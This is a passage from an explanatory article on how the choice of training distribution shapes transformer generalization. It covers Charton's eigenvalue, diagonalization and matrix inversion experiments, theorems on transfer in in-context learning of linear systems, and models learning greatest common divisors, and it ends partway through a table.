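The advantage grew with matrix size. On 8×8 matrices, the Gaussian-trained model reached 99% accuracy on the Wigner test set after 11.4 million examples, and the Laplace-trained model did so after 13.2 million. The best Wigner-trained model solved 0.5% of the same test set after 36 million examples. That model had not learned its own task, so its scores of zero on the other families are not evidence about transfer.

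The same pattern holds for 8×8 Marchenko–Pastur matrices, which are covariance matrices. The model trained on them solved only 20% of new ones after 36 million examples, while the Laplace-trained model solved 97%.

For 10×10 matrices, Charton used deeper encoders. A Laplace-trained model with eight layers reached 100% accuracy on Wigner matrices after 12.9 million examples, and a Gaussian-trained model with 12 layers did so after 23.1 million. The best Wigner-trained models in the 2021 paper had reached 25% after 360 million examples. Those models were shallower, and Charton remarks that larger models learn faster, so the training distribution may not account for the whole difference, and the 8×8 comparison is better evidence of its effect.

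Transfer to Marchenko–Pastur matrices became weaker as size increased:

| Training family | 5×5 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 99% | 41% | 3% |
| Laplace | 100% | 97% | 74% |

On the other six families, both models still scored 97% or more at every size.

### Why might Laplace and Gaussian spectra work better?

Charton observes that models trained on bounded spectra generalize less well than models trained on unbounded ones. The results for uniform and Gaussian training fit this pattern. Both distributions give independent eigenvalues of both signs, but only the uniform distribution is bounded. The uniform-trained model scored 76% on Gaussian spectra, 70% on Laplace spectra and 2% on Marchenko–Pastur matrices, while the Gaussian-trained model scored 99% or 100% on each.

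On absolute Wigner matrices, the Wigner-trained model scored 1% and the uniform-trained model scored 92%. Charton counts both training spectra as bounded, so boundedness does not explain why Wigner training did so much worse. The Wigner spectrum is bounded only in the limit of large matrices. Charton draws the entries from a Gaussian, so the eigenvalues of a 5×5 matrix can take any value, although large ones are rare.

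The training data clearly needs eigenvalues of both signs, given how the positive-trained models failed. This is not sufficient, because Wigner matrices also have both.

A more promising explanation is that the eigenvalues of a Wigner matrix depend on each other. Random matrix theory gives their exact joint density when the entries are Gaussian and the diagonal entries have twice the variance of the others:

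p(λ₁, …, λₙ) ∝ exp(−Σ λᵢ² / 4s²) · Π |λᵢ − λⱼ|

The product runs over all pairs of eigenvalues. Without it, the formula would describe n independent Gaussian numbers, so Charton's Gaussian family is, up to scale, the Wigner family with this product removed. The product is close to zero whenever two eigenvalues are close together, so matrices with such eigenvalues are rare in the Wigner family, an effect called eigenvalue repulsion.

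Repulsion also makes it very unlikely that all the eigenvalues fall on the same side of zero, because they would have to crowd into half of their usual range. *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices* (2008) shows that the probability of only positive eigenvalues is at most 1/2ⁿ, since such a matrix must also have only positive diagonal entries. The true probability is much lower. Bhargava, Cremona and colleagues (2015), in *What is the probability that a random integral quadratic form …*, derived an exact formula for the chance that a Gaussian matrix has eigenvalues of both signs. Subtracting that chance from 1 and halving the result gives the probability that all the eigenvalues are positive.

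| Size | Independent signs | Gaussian Wigner matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 1 in 32 | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 8×8 | 1 in 256 | about 1 in a billion |
| 10×10 | 1 in 1,024 | less than 1 in 10 billion |

The last column assumes that diagonal entries have twice the variance of off-diagonal entries. Charton describes all entries as having the same standard deviation, so the values for his matrices will differ somewhat.

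Given these probabilities, matrices with only positive eigenvalues are effectively absent from the Wigner training data. At size 5×5, there are about 500 among 3.6 million Wigner matrices, compared with about 75,000 among 2.4 million matrices with independent signs. At size 8×8, a run of 36 million Wigner matrices will most likely contain none, while a run of the same length with independent signs contains about 140,000.

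The lack of positive matrices in the training set cannot explain all of the failures, however. The Wigner-trained model also failed on 64% of the Gaussian test set, where only 1 in 32 matrices has all positive eigenvalues. About 62% of the matrices in that set have two or three positive eigenvalues out of five, as is typical of Wigner matrices. Failing on every matrix with a less balanced split would account for only 38 of the 64 percentage points. The remaining failures must come from matrices that are unusual in some other way, such as having eigenvalues close together or one eigenvalue much larger than the others.

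### Does the range of sizes matter?

The magnitude of a matrix also varies more in some families than in others. One measure of magnitude is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the squared entries. For 5×5 matrices, the standard deviation of this sum is about 38% of its mean for Wigner matrices, 40% for uniform spectra, 63% for Gaussian spectra and 100% for Laplace spectra.

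Wigner and uniform training data are nearly equal on this measure, so the range of sizes can't explain the gap between 1% and 92% on absolute Wigner matrices. Independence remains the more likely reason, although the two spectra also differ in shape. The range of sizes does match how far the other three families transferred, with uniform training transferring least, Gaussian further, and Laplace furthest.

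It would also explain why Marchenko–Pastur matrices were the hardest test. With the standard deviation that Charton gives for the entries of N, the average eigenvalue of a 5×5 Marchenko–Pastur matrix is about 29, which is already beyond the semicircle's edge at 26. The gap widens for larger matrices because the average grows in proportion to n and the edge only in proportion to √n. For 10×10 matrices, the average is 58 and the edge is 37. Laplace training supplies more large eigenvalues than Gaussian training with the same standard deviation, and models trained that way kept more of their accuracy as the matrices grew. Charton doesn't give the scale of the replacement eigenvalues, so this account can't be checked against exact ranges.

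I inferred all of this from a table that Charton did not design to separate the causes. A direct test would draw each eigenvalue independently from the semicircle density, which would keep the shape and limits of the Wigner spectrum but remove the repulsion. If the resulting model did much better than the Wigner-trained one on positive matrices, independence would be the reason. None of the seven families provides this test. The absolute Wigner family comes closest, because taking absolute values weakens the repulsion. For example, eigenvalues of 10 and −10.1 are far apart before the change and close together after it. But taking absolute values also changes the signs, so this family does not isolate the effect of independence.

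### Diagonalization

To diagonalize a matrix, a model has to find the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. For a 5×5 matrix M, it writes five eigenvalues and a 5×5 matrix H whose columns are the eigenvectors. The answer counts as correct if HᵀMH matches the diagonal matrix of predicted eigenvalues within 5%.

This took roughly ten times as much data, and the ranking was similar. After 80 million examples, the Wigner-trained model solved 93% of Wigner matrices, 15% to 18% of the uniform, Gaussian and Laplace test sets, and none of the positive ones. The Laplace-trained model solved 94% of Wigner matrices and between 70% and 84% of each of the other sets. Its broader training data did not lower its accuracy on Wigner matrices, and it reached 90% on them after 36.9 million examples, compared with 49.5 million for the Wigner-trained model.

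Charton also examined what goes wrong when a model fails on matrices like those it trained on. One diagonalization model solved 92.0% of 50,000 test matrices, but it predicted the eigenvalues within 1% in 99.9% of cases. The columns of H nearly always had length 1, as they should, and almost all the failures came from columns that were not quite perpendicular. A model for 6×6 matrices solved only 43% but still predicted the eigenvalues within 1% in 99.6% of cases, so a model can score low on diagonalization even when its eigenvalues are nearly always accurate.

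The condition number of H, which is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, predicts these failures. If the columns of H are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the condition number is 1. Classifying an answer as right when the condition number is below 1.045, and wrong otherwise, was correct for 99.3% of the model's answers.

### Inversion and the edge-case hypothesis

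The inverse of a matrix M is the matrix that gives the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, when multiplied by M. Charton trained a model to invert 5×5 matrices that were not necessarily symmetric, and counted a prediction P as correct if PM was within 5% of the identity. The model solved 89.0% of its test set by this measure, and 98.2% of its predictions were within 5% of the true inverse.

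The gap arises because multiplying by M can magnify a small error in P, by an amount limited by the condition number of M. The average condition number was 15.8 for matrices that the model inverted correctly and 640.5 for those it did not. The rule that the model succeeds when the condition number is below 62 was right in 98.0% of cases. A user could apply this rule without running the model, since it uses only the input.

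Laplace and Gaussian spectra may work well because they contain more edge cases, or problems that are extreme for the task. Charton tested this explanation on matrix inversion. The edge cases would be matrices with large eigenvalues when the task is finding eigenvalues, and matrices with large condition numbers when the task is inversion. If so, matrices with uniform spectra should be the worst training data for inversion, because their condition numbers are the smallest and vary the least. Laplace and Marchenko–Pastur matrices should be the best.

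| Family | Median condition number | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.3 | 38.9 |
| Gaussian | 9.0 | 57.4 |
| Wigner | 9.4 | 52.0 |
| Laplace | 14.1 | 99.5 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 190 | 5,293 |

The scores for inverting symmetric 5×5 matrices do not follow that order. The columns are a selection of the test families, in percent.

| Training family | Wigner | Uniform | Laplace | Absolute Wigner | Marchenko–Pastur |
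|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wigner | 81 | 18 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform | 67 | 76 | 45 | 76 | 2 |
| Gaussian | 62 | 72 | 45 | 71 | 5 |
| Laplace | 65 | 75 | 49 | 76 | 7 |
| Absolute Wigner | 0 | 2 | 2 | 84 | 5 |
| Absolute Laplace | 0 | 3 | 2 | 87 | 17 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 0 | 3 | 2 | 85 | 16 |

Uniform training did about as well as Gaussian and Laplace training on most test sets, and Charton concluded that the hypothesis was wrong. Wigner and Gaussian matrices provide stronger evidence against it. They have almost the same condition numbers, yet on absolute Wigner matrices the Gaussian-trained model scored 71% and the Wigner-trained model 1%. The three families that transferred all have independent eigenvalues of both signs, which is further evidence that independence matters. Condition numbers may still matter a little, since Laplace training had a small lead on Marchenko–Pastur matrices.

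No model did well on Marchenko–Pastur matrices, not even the one trained on them. These matrices have a median condition number of 190, and most are far above the threshold of 62 from the earlier inversion experiment. That threshold came from a different model and a different kind of matrix, but it suggests that this test set is hard for a model trained on any distribution.

In matrix inversion, unlike in the eigenvalue task, training on broad data lowered accuracy on some test matrices. On Wigner matrices, the Wigner-trained model scored 81% and the Laplace-trained model 65%. On absolute Wigner matrices, the three models trained only on positive eigenvalues scored 84% to 87%, compared with 76% for the Laplace-trained model. It is unclear whether more training would close these gaps. Broad data may slow learning on a hard task, or a model of this size may be unable to invert every kind of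 matrix well.

Neither possibility would make a completely general inverter achievable. *Rethinking Neural-based Matrix Inversion* (2025) gives proofs that, under mild assumptions, a neural network trained end to end can't invert matrices accurately across the whole space of n×n matrices. The 1×1 case suggests why. The inverse of x is 1/x, which jumps from very large negative values to very large positive ones as x crosses zero, and a continuous function can't reproduce that jump. The training distribution determines where an inverter works well, but no distribution can make it work well on every matrix.

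Charton concludes in the slides for a later talk, *Problem solving as a translation task*, that special "robust" distributions exist, that models learn faster from them, and that they seem not to depend on the problem. The eigenvalue and diagonalization results support this. The inversion results support it only in part, because Laplace training transferred widely but did worse than specialized training on several test sets.

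### Do these results rule out interpolation?

Charton argues that transformers do not interpolate between memorized examples, because they reach 100% accuracy on positive matrices even though the training and test sets hardly overlap. Only 0.4% of 8×8 matrices and 0.1% of 10×10 matrices with Gaussian or Laplace spectra have all positive eigenvalues.

In a training set of 36 million examples, 0.4% is about 140,000 matrices and 0.1% is about 35,000. A Laplace-trained model was therefore trained on many matrices with only positive eigenvalues, so the positive test sets are a rare part of its training distribution rather than outside it. The result is strong evidence that a model can learn a rare kind of problem from data that mostly contains other kinds, but weaker evidence about problems the generator never produces.

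High accuracy on new matrices from the training family already makes literal lookup implausible, and this is a better argument against memorization than one that relies on positive matrices. A symmetric 8×8 matrix has 36 independent entries. If 36 million points were spread evenly through a ball in 36 dimensions, the nearest one to a new point would typically be about 60% of the ball's radius away. The training matrices do not fill a ball evenly, so this is only a rough guide, but copying or averaging the answers of such distant neighbors would rarely give eigenvalues correct within a few percent.

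A model can compute its answers rather than memorize them and still not have learned a general method. The Wigner-trained 5×5 model scored 100% on its own family without memorizing it, yet it failed on 99% of absolute Wigner matrices. Whatever it had learned agreed with the true rule on typical training problems but not elsewhere, just as |x| equals x for positive numbers but not for negative ones. The Gaussian-trained 10×10 model worked on a much wider range of matrices, but it too failed on 97% of Marchenko–Pastur matrices.

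Charton also suggests that his results may be a counterexample to Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster's argument that a model trained on synthetic problems is limited by which problems its generator can produce. He reasons that if models can generalize far from their training data, training on solvable problems might prepare them for hard ones. His experiments do not test this, because the generators for the Laplace and Gaussian families could produce every kind of matrix in the test sets, and standard software easily finds the eigenvalues of all of them.

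### Later work

The 7×7 results still come from only one researcher's runs. The code is public, and *Source code for the papers Linear algebra with transformers* on GitHub has instructions for rerunning all seven training experiments, but the closest studies from 2025 and 2026 change the task or the model instead of repeating the test.

Padmanabhan and Brugiapaglia (2026), in *Approximating Matrix Functions with Deep Neural Networks and Transformers*, reused Charton's code for functions of matrices. One task was the matrix sign function, which keeps a matrix's eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with 1 or −1 according to its sign. They did not test their models on other spectra, so their work neither confirms nor contradicts the transfer result. It does show that accuracy can depend heavily on how numbers are written. On 3×3 matrices, with a tolerance of 1%, accuracy on the sign function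 was 88.41% with one token per number and 21.26% with two. Charton's cross-tests used two different ways of writing the input, so a replication would ideally use only one.

*Neural Sum-of-Squares* (2025) found a similar asymmetry in another problem. It uses a transformer to help certify that a polynomial is never negative, which is possible when the polynomial is a sum of squares. A matrix describes each such sum, and the generator can make it dense, sparse, block diagonal or low in rank. A model trained on dense matrices did well on other dense ones but struggled with different structures, while a model trained on sparse matrices generalized well to the other structures. The relevant property here was the pattern of zeros, rather than the spectrum as with Wigner matrices.

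*An Encoder-Transformer Architecture for Recognition of the Jordan Structure of a Matrix* (2026) also reports a positive result: its model still performed well on matrices built differently from its training data. The model recognizes a matrix's Jordan structure, which describes how repeated eigenvalues can leave a matrix without a full set of eigenvectors. The researchers made each test matrix by adding a small random matrix to one with a known Jordan structure and zero as its only eigenvalue. They did not compare several training distributions, so the result doesn't show which feature of the training data made the transfer possible.

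*Learning to Discover Iterative Spectral Algorithms* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by training a network on eigenvalues alone. It uses diagonal matrices with synthetic spectra, which takes much less computation than working with full matrices. The training matrices have up to about a thousand rows, and the trained model handles real matrices with up to about a million. This increase in size is far larger than any in Charton's experiments, but it works only if the real matrices have a spectral structure similar to the training data's.

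## When does theory guarantee transfer from one family of matrices to another?

Charton measured whether models trained on one family of matrices transferred to others, but no theorem predicts his results. Proofs exist for a much simpler transformer on a related task. They show that if the training matrices meet a certain condition, the model transfers to every other family.

### A transformer small enough to analyze

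The proofs concern in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The prompt lists pairs of vectors (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) that follow one rule, then gives a new vector x, and the model must predict its y. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts in which every pair satisfies Ay = x for the same invertible matrix A, so y = A⁻¹x. The matrix changes from prompt to prompt, and the model never sees it directly.

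The model is a single layer of linear attention, which is ordinary attention without the softmax step that turns scores into weights summing to 1. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that such a layer can perform one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and that training finds weights that do so. Cole and colleagues observed that most blocks of weights ended up close to zero after training, so they analyzed a version with only two weight matrices, P and Q:

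prediction = P · (average of yᵢxᵢᵀ) · Q · x

Since yᵢ = A⁻¹xᵢ, the average equals A⁻¹ times the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. As the prompt gets longer, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ approaches the inputs' covariance matrix C, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The prediction therefore approaches PA⁻¹CQx, while the right answer is A⁻¹x. In this limit, setting P to the identity matrix I and Q to C⁻¹ gives the right answer for every A. Transfer depends on whether training can end at some other P and Q that work only for the training matrices.

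A test can differ from training in two ways here. A task shift changes the distribution of A, and an input shift changes the distribution of the vectors x.

### Ruling out the wrong solutions

Suppose that C = I and that all training matrices are 2×2 and diagonal. Let P have 1 and 2 on its diagonal, and let Q have 1 and ½. If A⁻¹ has a and b on its diagonal, then PA⁻¹Q has 1·a·1 = a and 2·b·½ = b, so the model makes no errors on its training problems. But if A⁻¹ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the model uses the rows (2, ½) and (2, 2) instead and fails.

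The wrong solution remains possible because diagonal matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. The centralizer of a set of matrices consists of all matrices that commute with every member of the set. The centralizer of the diagonal training matrices contains every diagonal matrix, and any invertible diagonal matrix can serve as P if Q is its inverse.

Adding the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) to the training set forces P to be a multiple of the identity. If P has p and q on its diagonal, the upper right entry of PM is p and that of MP is q, so the two products can be equal only if p = q. Q must then be the identity divided by the same number, so the two factors cancel and the model is correct for every A. A centralizer that contains only multiples of the identity is called trivial. The training matrices in this example are all symmetric, but the model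 is also correct for nonsymmetric matrices, such as rotations.

The exact condition depends on ratios of training matrices. To fit the training data, P and Q must satisfy PA⁻¹CQ = A⁻¹, or equivalently CQ = AP⁻¹A⁻¹, for every training matrix A. Since CQ does not depend on A, AP⁻¹A⁻¹ must be the same for every training matrix, which is true exactly when P commutes with the ratio A₂⁻¹A₁ for every pair of training matrices. (Cole and colleagues write the ratio as A₁A₂⁻¹, but the order does not affect whether the centralizer is trivial.) Two training matrices are never enough, because their ratio commutes with itself. If the training set includes the identity, as the diagonal matrices do, each training matrix equals its ratio to the identity, so one can check the matrices directly.

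### What the theorem guarantees

Cole and colleagues call a training distribution diverse relative to a test distribution if every pair P and Q that is optimal for training, in the limit of unlimited data, is also optimal for the test. This holds if the support of the training distribution contains that of the test distribution. It also holds for any test distribution if the ratios of the training matrices have a trivial centralizer. The proofs assume that the matrices and their inverses are bounded.

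For a diverse training distribution, the error under a task shift is at most a constant times the sum of three terms:

- the error on the training distribution
- the distance between the trained weights and the optimal ones
- the difference between the two task distributions, divided by the number of examples in the test prompt

All three shrink to zero as the number of training matrices and the prompt lengths grow. If the centralizer is trivial, the guarantee covers even the worst matrix in the test support, although training minimizes only an average.

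Researchers trained a model on 10×10 matrices with random eigenvectors and eigenvalues between 1 and 2, then tested it on matrices with eigenvalues from other intervals. With longer test prompts, the error nearly matched the error on the training distribution.

Training data fail the condition when all the matrices share one set of eigenvectors, as the diagonal matrices in the example do. Cole and colleagues prove that some weights then have zero training error but a lasting error on matrices with other eigenvectors. Training does not necessarily produce such weights. When the team trained only on multiples of the identity, a model that started near P = Q = I still transferred to more varied matrices. A model that started near a different pair of weights, which fit the training data equally well, did worse on the same test.

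*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) solves the training process exactly for tasks that all share the eigenvectors of C. Its formulas show how training can reach a wrong solution without starting near it. Along each eigenvector, the data determine only the product of P and Q. If the two start equal and small, they stay equal, and for long prompts each ends up as C^(−½). Unless the inputs vary equally in all directions, this P is not a multiple of the identity, so the model would fail on matrices with other eigenvectors.

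### Why more data does not fix an input shift

The optimal Q is C⁻¹, so the trained weights encode C, the covariance of the training inputs. If the test inputs have covariance C′ instead, the average over the prompt approaches A⁻¹C′ as the prompt grows, and the prediction approaches A⁻¹C′C⁻¹x. For example, doubling all test inputs makes C′ equal to 4C, so the model's answers become four times too large. A longer prompt or more training data from the same distribution doesn't correct this error, because the average still approaches A⁻¹C′ and Q still approaches C⁻¹.

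Cole and colleagues therefore derive an error bound for input shifts with a term that is proportional to the size of C − C′ and does not shrink with more data. In their experiments, a model trained on inputs with independent coordinates failed when the coordinates were correlated. A model with more layers may be less affected. Von Oswald and colleagues found that several attention layers can correct step by step for the curvature of the regression loss, which depends on the covariance of the inputs in the prompt.

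### Random matrices from Schrödinger equations

If the entries of a matrix are independent draws from a continuous distribution, a few samples will almost certainly have a trivial centralizer. Matrices from physics are more constrained. In *A theory of diversity for random matrices*, Cole, Lu and Sehgal (2026) study Schrödinger operators, which come from quantum mechanics and turn a function u into −u″ + V·u, where V is a potential. Replacing the domain of u, an interval, with M grid points turns the operator into an M×M matrix K + V, where K is a fixed matrix that approximates the −u″ term and V is now a diagonal matrix of the potential's values at the grid points. Each value is independently one of two numbers, with probabilities p and 1 − p.

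Among N such random matrices, the probability of a trivial centralizer is at least

1 − M(M − 1) · (1 − 2p²(1 − p)²)^(N/2)

The chance of failure thus falls exponentially with N. The researchers prove a stronger bound for a training set that also includes K itself, which is available because it is a known part of the equation. For p = ½, the two bounds guarantee a 99% chance with these numbers of random matrices:

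| Grid points | Random matrices only | With K added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 140 | 14 |
| 100 | about 210 | 7 |

With K added, larger matrices need fewer samples, because a potential with more random values is less likely to preserve the structure of K. In practice, fewer matrices than the bounds require may be enough.

These results concern the centralizer of the matrices, while the transfer theorem concerns their ratios. Adding a training prompt in which every y equals its x puts the identity in the training set, so the results also apply to the ratios.

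A program can also check a given training set directly. Because XA = AX is linear in the entries of X, the program can stack the equations for all the training matrices and compute the rank of the result. For d×d matrices, the centralizer is trivial exactly when the rank is d² − 1. The team repeated this check 300 times for each sample size and found that the share of 5×5 training sets with a trivial centralizer rose quickly toward 1, except when p was small. In that case most potentials are nearly constant, and adding a constant to K does not change its eigenvectors.

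They also trained linear transformers on matrices from one discretization method and tested them on matrices from another, and trained on one kind of potential and tested on another. In each case, the error kept falling in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples in the test prompt.

### Tasks that lie between the training tasks

A related theorem concerns regression tasks of the form y = w·x, where y is a single number and the vector w defines the task. Suppose x has three coordinates and every training w points along the first axis. The other two coordinates never matter, so a model can learn to ignore them. If half of the training vectors w point along the first axis and half along the second, the model has to use both coordinates. It may then solve tasks where w points diagonally between those axes, even though training included no such tasks.

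Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* that a one-layer linear attention model trained on the union of any number of perpendicular subspaces of dimension r generalizes to their entire span. For example, with two subspaces, r = 5, noise-free answers and prompts of 100 examples, the expected squared error stays below 0.5 for every subspace between the two, compared with 5 for always answering zero.

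Training on only one subspace does not have this effect. If the test subspace makes an angle θ with the training subspace, the squared error approaches r·sin²(θ) plus the noise as the prompts get longer. This error remains because the optimal model takes one gradient step and projects the result onto the span of the training tasks, which removes the part of w outside that span. At 90°, the projection removes all of w, so the model does no better than always answering zero.

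Unlike Charton's positive test matrices, the diagonal tasks are outside the training distribution, because they have zero probability in the theorem's limit. The experiments closely approximate this limit, with a variance of 0.00001 outside the chosen subspaces. A six-layer GPT-2-type model with ordinary nonlinear attention matched the theory in both cases. It also learned mixtures of three cosine functions after training on each cosine separately, but not after training on only one.

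### From specialized to general solutions

Most training distributions are not unions of subspaces. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied task diversity on a continuous scale. They drew w from a cap on the unit sphere in ten dimensions, which contains all the unit vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction and becomes the whole sphere at φ = 180°. They trained GPT-2-style models with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15° and tested them on narrow bands across the whole sphere.

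Below about 120°, the models did well inside the cap and worse outside it. At about 120° and above, they did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite to the center of the cap. Noise in the answers moved the transition to about 135°. The transition happened at about the same angle for models with two, three and ten layers and for other numbers of dimensions.

A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, so training omits only 6% of the tasks. In three dimensions the cap covers 75%, and the transition still comes at around 120°, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a small extrapolation.

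Even a narrow cap contains vectors that span the whole space, so the span of the training tasks cannot explain why these models needed 120°. Each subspace in the subspace experiments contains −w whenever it contains w, while a cap below 90° never contains both. Neither team tested whether this difference matters.

Specialization also helps when the prompt contains few examples. In that setting, models trained on narrow caps used what they had learned about likely tasks to beat ordinary least squares, which chooses the w that minimizes the squared error on the examples. An ideal statistical estimator for the training distribution would never infer a w outside the cap, because it would give such tasks zero probability. Models trained on caps of 45° or more did better than this estimator on tasks far outside the cap, so their transfer depends on not fitting the training distribution perfectly.

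The number of distinct tasks matters as well. Goddard and colleagues varied φ and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, across 480 models. Some models only memorized their tasks, some generalized within the cap, and some generalized to the whole sphere, which required both a wide cap and enough tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates the same two aspects of diversity in a linear-attention model, using the number of distinct tasks and the covariance of the task distribution.

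### Failures of in-context least squares

Models trained on many regression tasks can look as if they have learned least squares without having done so. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace, with 40 examples per prompt, and tested them on inputs from the perpendicular subspace. The models' error rose sharply, although least squares works equally well in both subspaces. Restricting the task vectors instead of the inputs gave very similar results.

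Even on prompts like those in training, the model's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares once there were enough examples to determine w. Goddard and colleagues found a smaller gap: their general models performed much like least squares but did not reach zero error after ten noise-free examples.

These failures do not contradict the theorems. The subspace result predicts complete failure when the training and test tasks come from perpendicular subspaces, which is its 90° case. Confining the inputs is an input shift, for which no guarantee exists. The results do rule out the stronger claim that training on regression produces a general least-squares procedure. Hill and colleagues also reject gradient descent as an explanation, but their evidence is weaker against a gradient step that uses a matrix like Q fitted to the training inputs, since this method would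 also fail on the new inputs.

The researchers also looked at the model's internal representations just before it produces an answer. For each prompt, they put the vectors for all the inputs into a matrix and computed its singular vectors, which give the directions in which the representations are largest. The top two directions were almost the same for every prompt from the training distribution, but varied across prompts from the perpendicular subspace.

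This pattern, which the paper calls a spectral signature, can identify unfamiliar prompts. The team measured how closely each prompt's top two directions matched the usual ones and defined a range meant to contain 95% of training-like prompts. The range contained 94% of new prompts from the training distribution but only 19% of those from the perpendicular subspace. For a model trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the signature depends on what the model trained on rather than on the subspace. A weaker signature was also associated with higher error.

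### How far this explains models that output eigenvalues

The diversity condition does not explain why Laplace training transferred in Charton's experiments and Wigner training did not. The condition is mainly about eigenvectors, and all seven of his families have random eigenvectors. Each family also has a multiple of the identity in its support, along with enough other matrices to make the centralizer trivial. All seven would therefore satisfy the condition, apart from the assumption that matrices and their inverses are bounded. In the linear-systems experiment, training on eigenvalues between 1 and 2 was enough for transfer to other ranges, while Charton's models trained on positive eigenvalues failed on nearly every matrix with a negative eigenvalue.

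Much of this is due to differences between the tasks. In a linear system, the prediction PA⁻¹CQx is linear in A⁻¹, so a model that is right on a few suitable matrices must be right on all of them. Eigenvalues are not a linear function of a matrix, and no similar argument applies. The linear model is also very small. For 5×5 matrices, P and Q have 50 weights in total, so the model has little capacity to learn a rule that works on common matrices but fails on rare ones, while Charton's multilayer transformers can represent such rules.

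The theorems also depend on which matrices are in the support, not on how often they appear. The support of the Wigner family includes every symmetric matrix, so the condition on supports would guarantee transfer to other families. Charton's Wigner-trained model, which had a finite training set, did not achieve this transfer.

The idea that training data should rule out solutions that are correct only on the training distribution does carry over. For example, a model trained to predict eigenvalues only on diagonal matrices could score 100% by copying the diagonal, and more diagonal matrices would not correct it. The transition from specialized to general solutions may be more relevant to Charton's models than the theorems are, because it occurs in full transformers and in some nonlinear tasks. Goddard and colleagues also found it in a classification task and in regression on the outputs of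 small neural networks, at angles from about 60° to 135°. No equivalent of the angle φ is known for families of spectra, so their results cannot be used to predict which family would be diverse enough.

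## How does the sampling of integers decide which common divisors are learned?

The transfer theorems for linear systems do not depend on how often each training problem appears, but frequency can matter a great deal for ordinary transformers. Charton showed this by training transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two positive integers, the largest integer that divides both. In base 10, a model trained on uniformly sampled pairs correctly predicted 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100, while one trained on log-uniformly sampled pairs correctly predicted 48, even though the two distributions have the same support.

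The GCD is also an obstacle in learning to calculate with fractions. In Charton's tests, models compared two fractions with nearly 100% accuracy, but solved at most 0.21% of problems whose answers had to be in lowest terms, which requires dividing the numerator and denominator by their GCD.

### Two test sets

The GCD models have four layers, read two integers as digits in some base B, and write the GCD in the same base. Each training epoch uses 300,000 newly generated pairs. After each epoch, Charton tested the model on two sets of 100,000 pairs.

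The natural test set consists of pairs of integers drawn uniformly from one to one million. For each pair in the stratified test set, the generator picks k uniformly from 1 to 100, draws two coprime integers (integers with no common divisor except 1), each at most one million divided by k, and multiplies both by k. This gives about 1,000 pairs for each greatest common divisor (GCD) from 1 to 100, and the score is the number of these GCDs that the model gets right.

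The two scores can differ widely because most random pairs have a small GCD. A random integer is divisible by k with probability 1/k, so two random integers are both divisible by k with probability 1/k². Their GCD is then exactly k if the numbers left after dividing by k are coprime. For large ranges, the probability of that is the same constant C whatever k is, so P(gcd = k) = C/k². These probabilities must sum to 1, and the sum of 1/k² over all positive integers is π²/6, so C = 6/π² and

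P(gcd = k) = 6/(π²k²)

About 60.8% of random integer pairs have a GCD of 1, so a model that always answers 1 scores about 61% on the natural test set. Charton's models in the prime bases 211 and 997 got only one GCD right and scored 61.3%.

By the same formula, 95.1% of random pairs have a GCD from 1 to 12, and only 0.6% have one from 51 to 100. A model could therefore reach 95% accuracy by getting only those first 12 GCDs right. Charton's base-60 model scored 95.0% with 28 of 100 GCDs correct. An example run in Charton's *Int2Int* manual reached 83.23% after one epoch, and all its correct answers came from eight GCDs: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 40. *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples* (Charton and Kempe, 2024) uses only the stratified score because ordinary accuracy makes such models look better than they are.

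### Three rules that predict the answers

Three rules describe nearly every answer of the models trained on uniform pairs:

1. The model gives one fixed answer to almost all pairs (99.9%) that have the same GCD.
2. Its correct answers are 1 and products of primes that divide the base.
3. For a pair with GCD k, it gives the largest of its correct answers that divides k.

In base 10, the GCDs up to 100 that the model predicts correctly are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The table applies the rules to sample pairs, and the answers match those Charton reports for each GCD.

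| Pair | GCD | Model's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,040 and 400,080 | 40 | 40 | 40 is a correct answer |
| 700,007 and 700,014 | 7 | 1 | Only 1 divides 7 |
| 300,015 and 300,030 | 15 | 5 | The model has not learned 3 |
| 600,030 and 600,060 | 30 | 10 | 10 is the largest that divides 30 |
| 320,032 and 320,064 | 32 | 16 | The model has learned 16 but not 32 |

The base matters because a number's last digits are enough to test divisibility by powers of the base's prime factors. In base 10, for example, the last two digits determine divisibility by 4 and 25, but divisibility by 3 or 7 depends on every digit. In base 2, the model can find the largest power of 2 that divides both numbers by counting the zeros at the end of each. The numbers 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100 in binary, and both end in at least two zeros, so the model correctly answers 4. But 7 and 14 are 111 and 1110, and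 111 doesn't end in a zero, so the model answers 1 instead of 7.

The rules also predict accuracy on the natural test set. If a model has learned all products of the base's primes, its accuracy should be the total probability of those GCDs. This total equals 6/π² multiplied by p²/(p² − 1) for each prime p that divides the base. For base 10, this gives 0.608 × 4/3 × 25/24, or 84.4%.

| Base | Its primes | Correct GCDs | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
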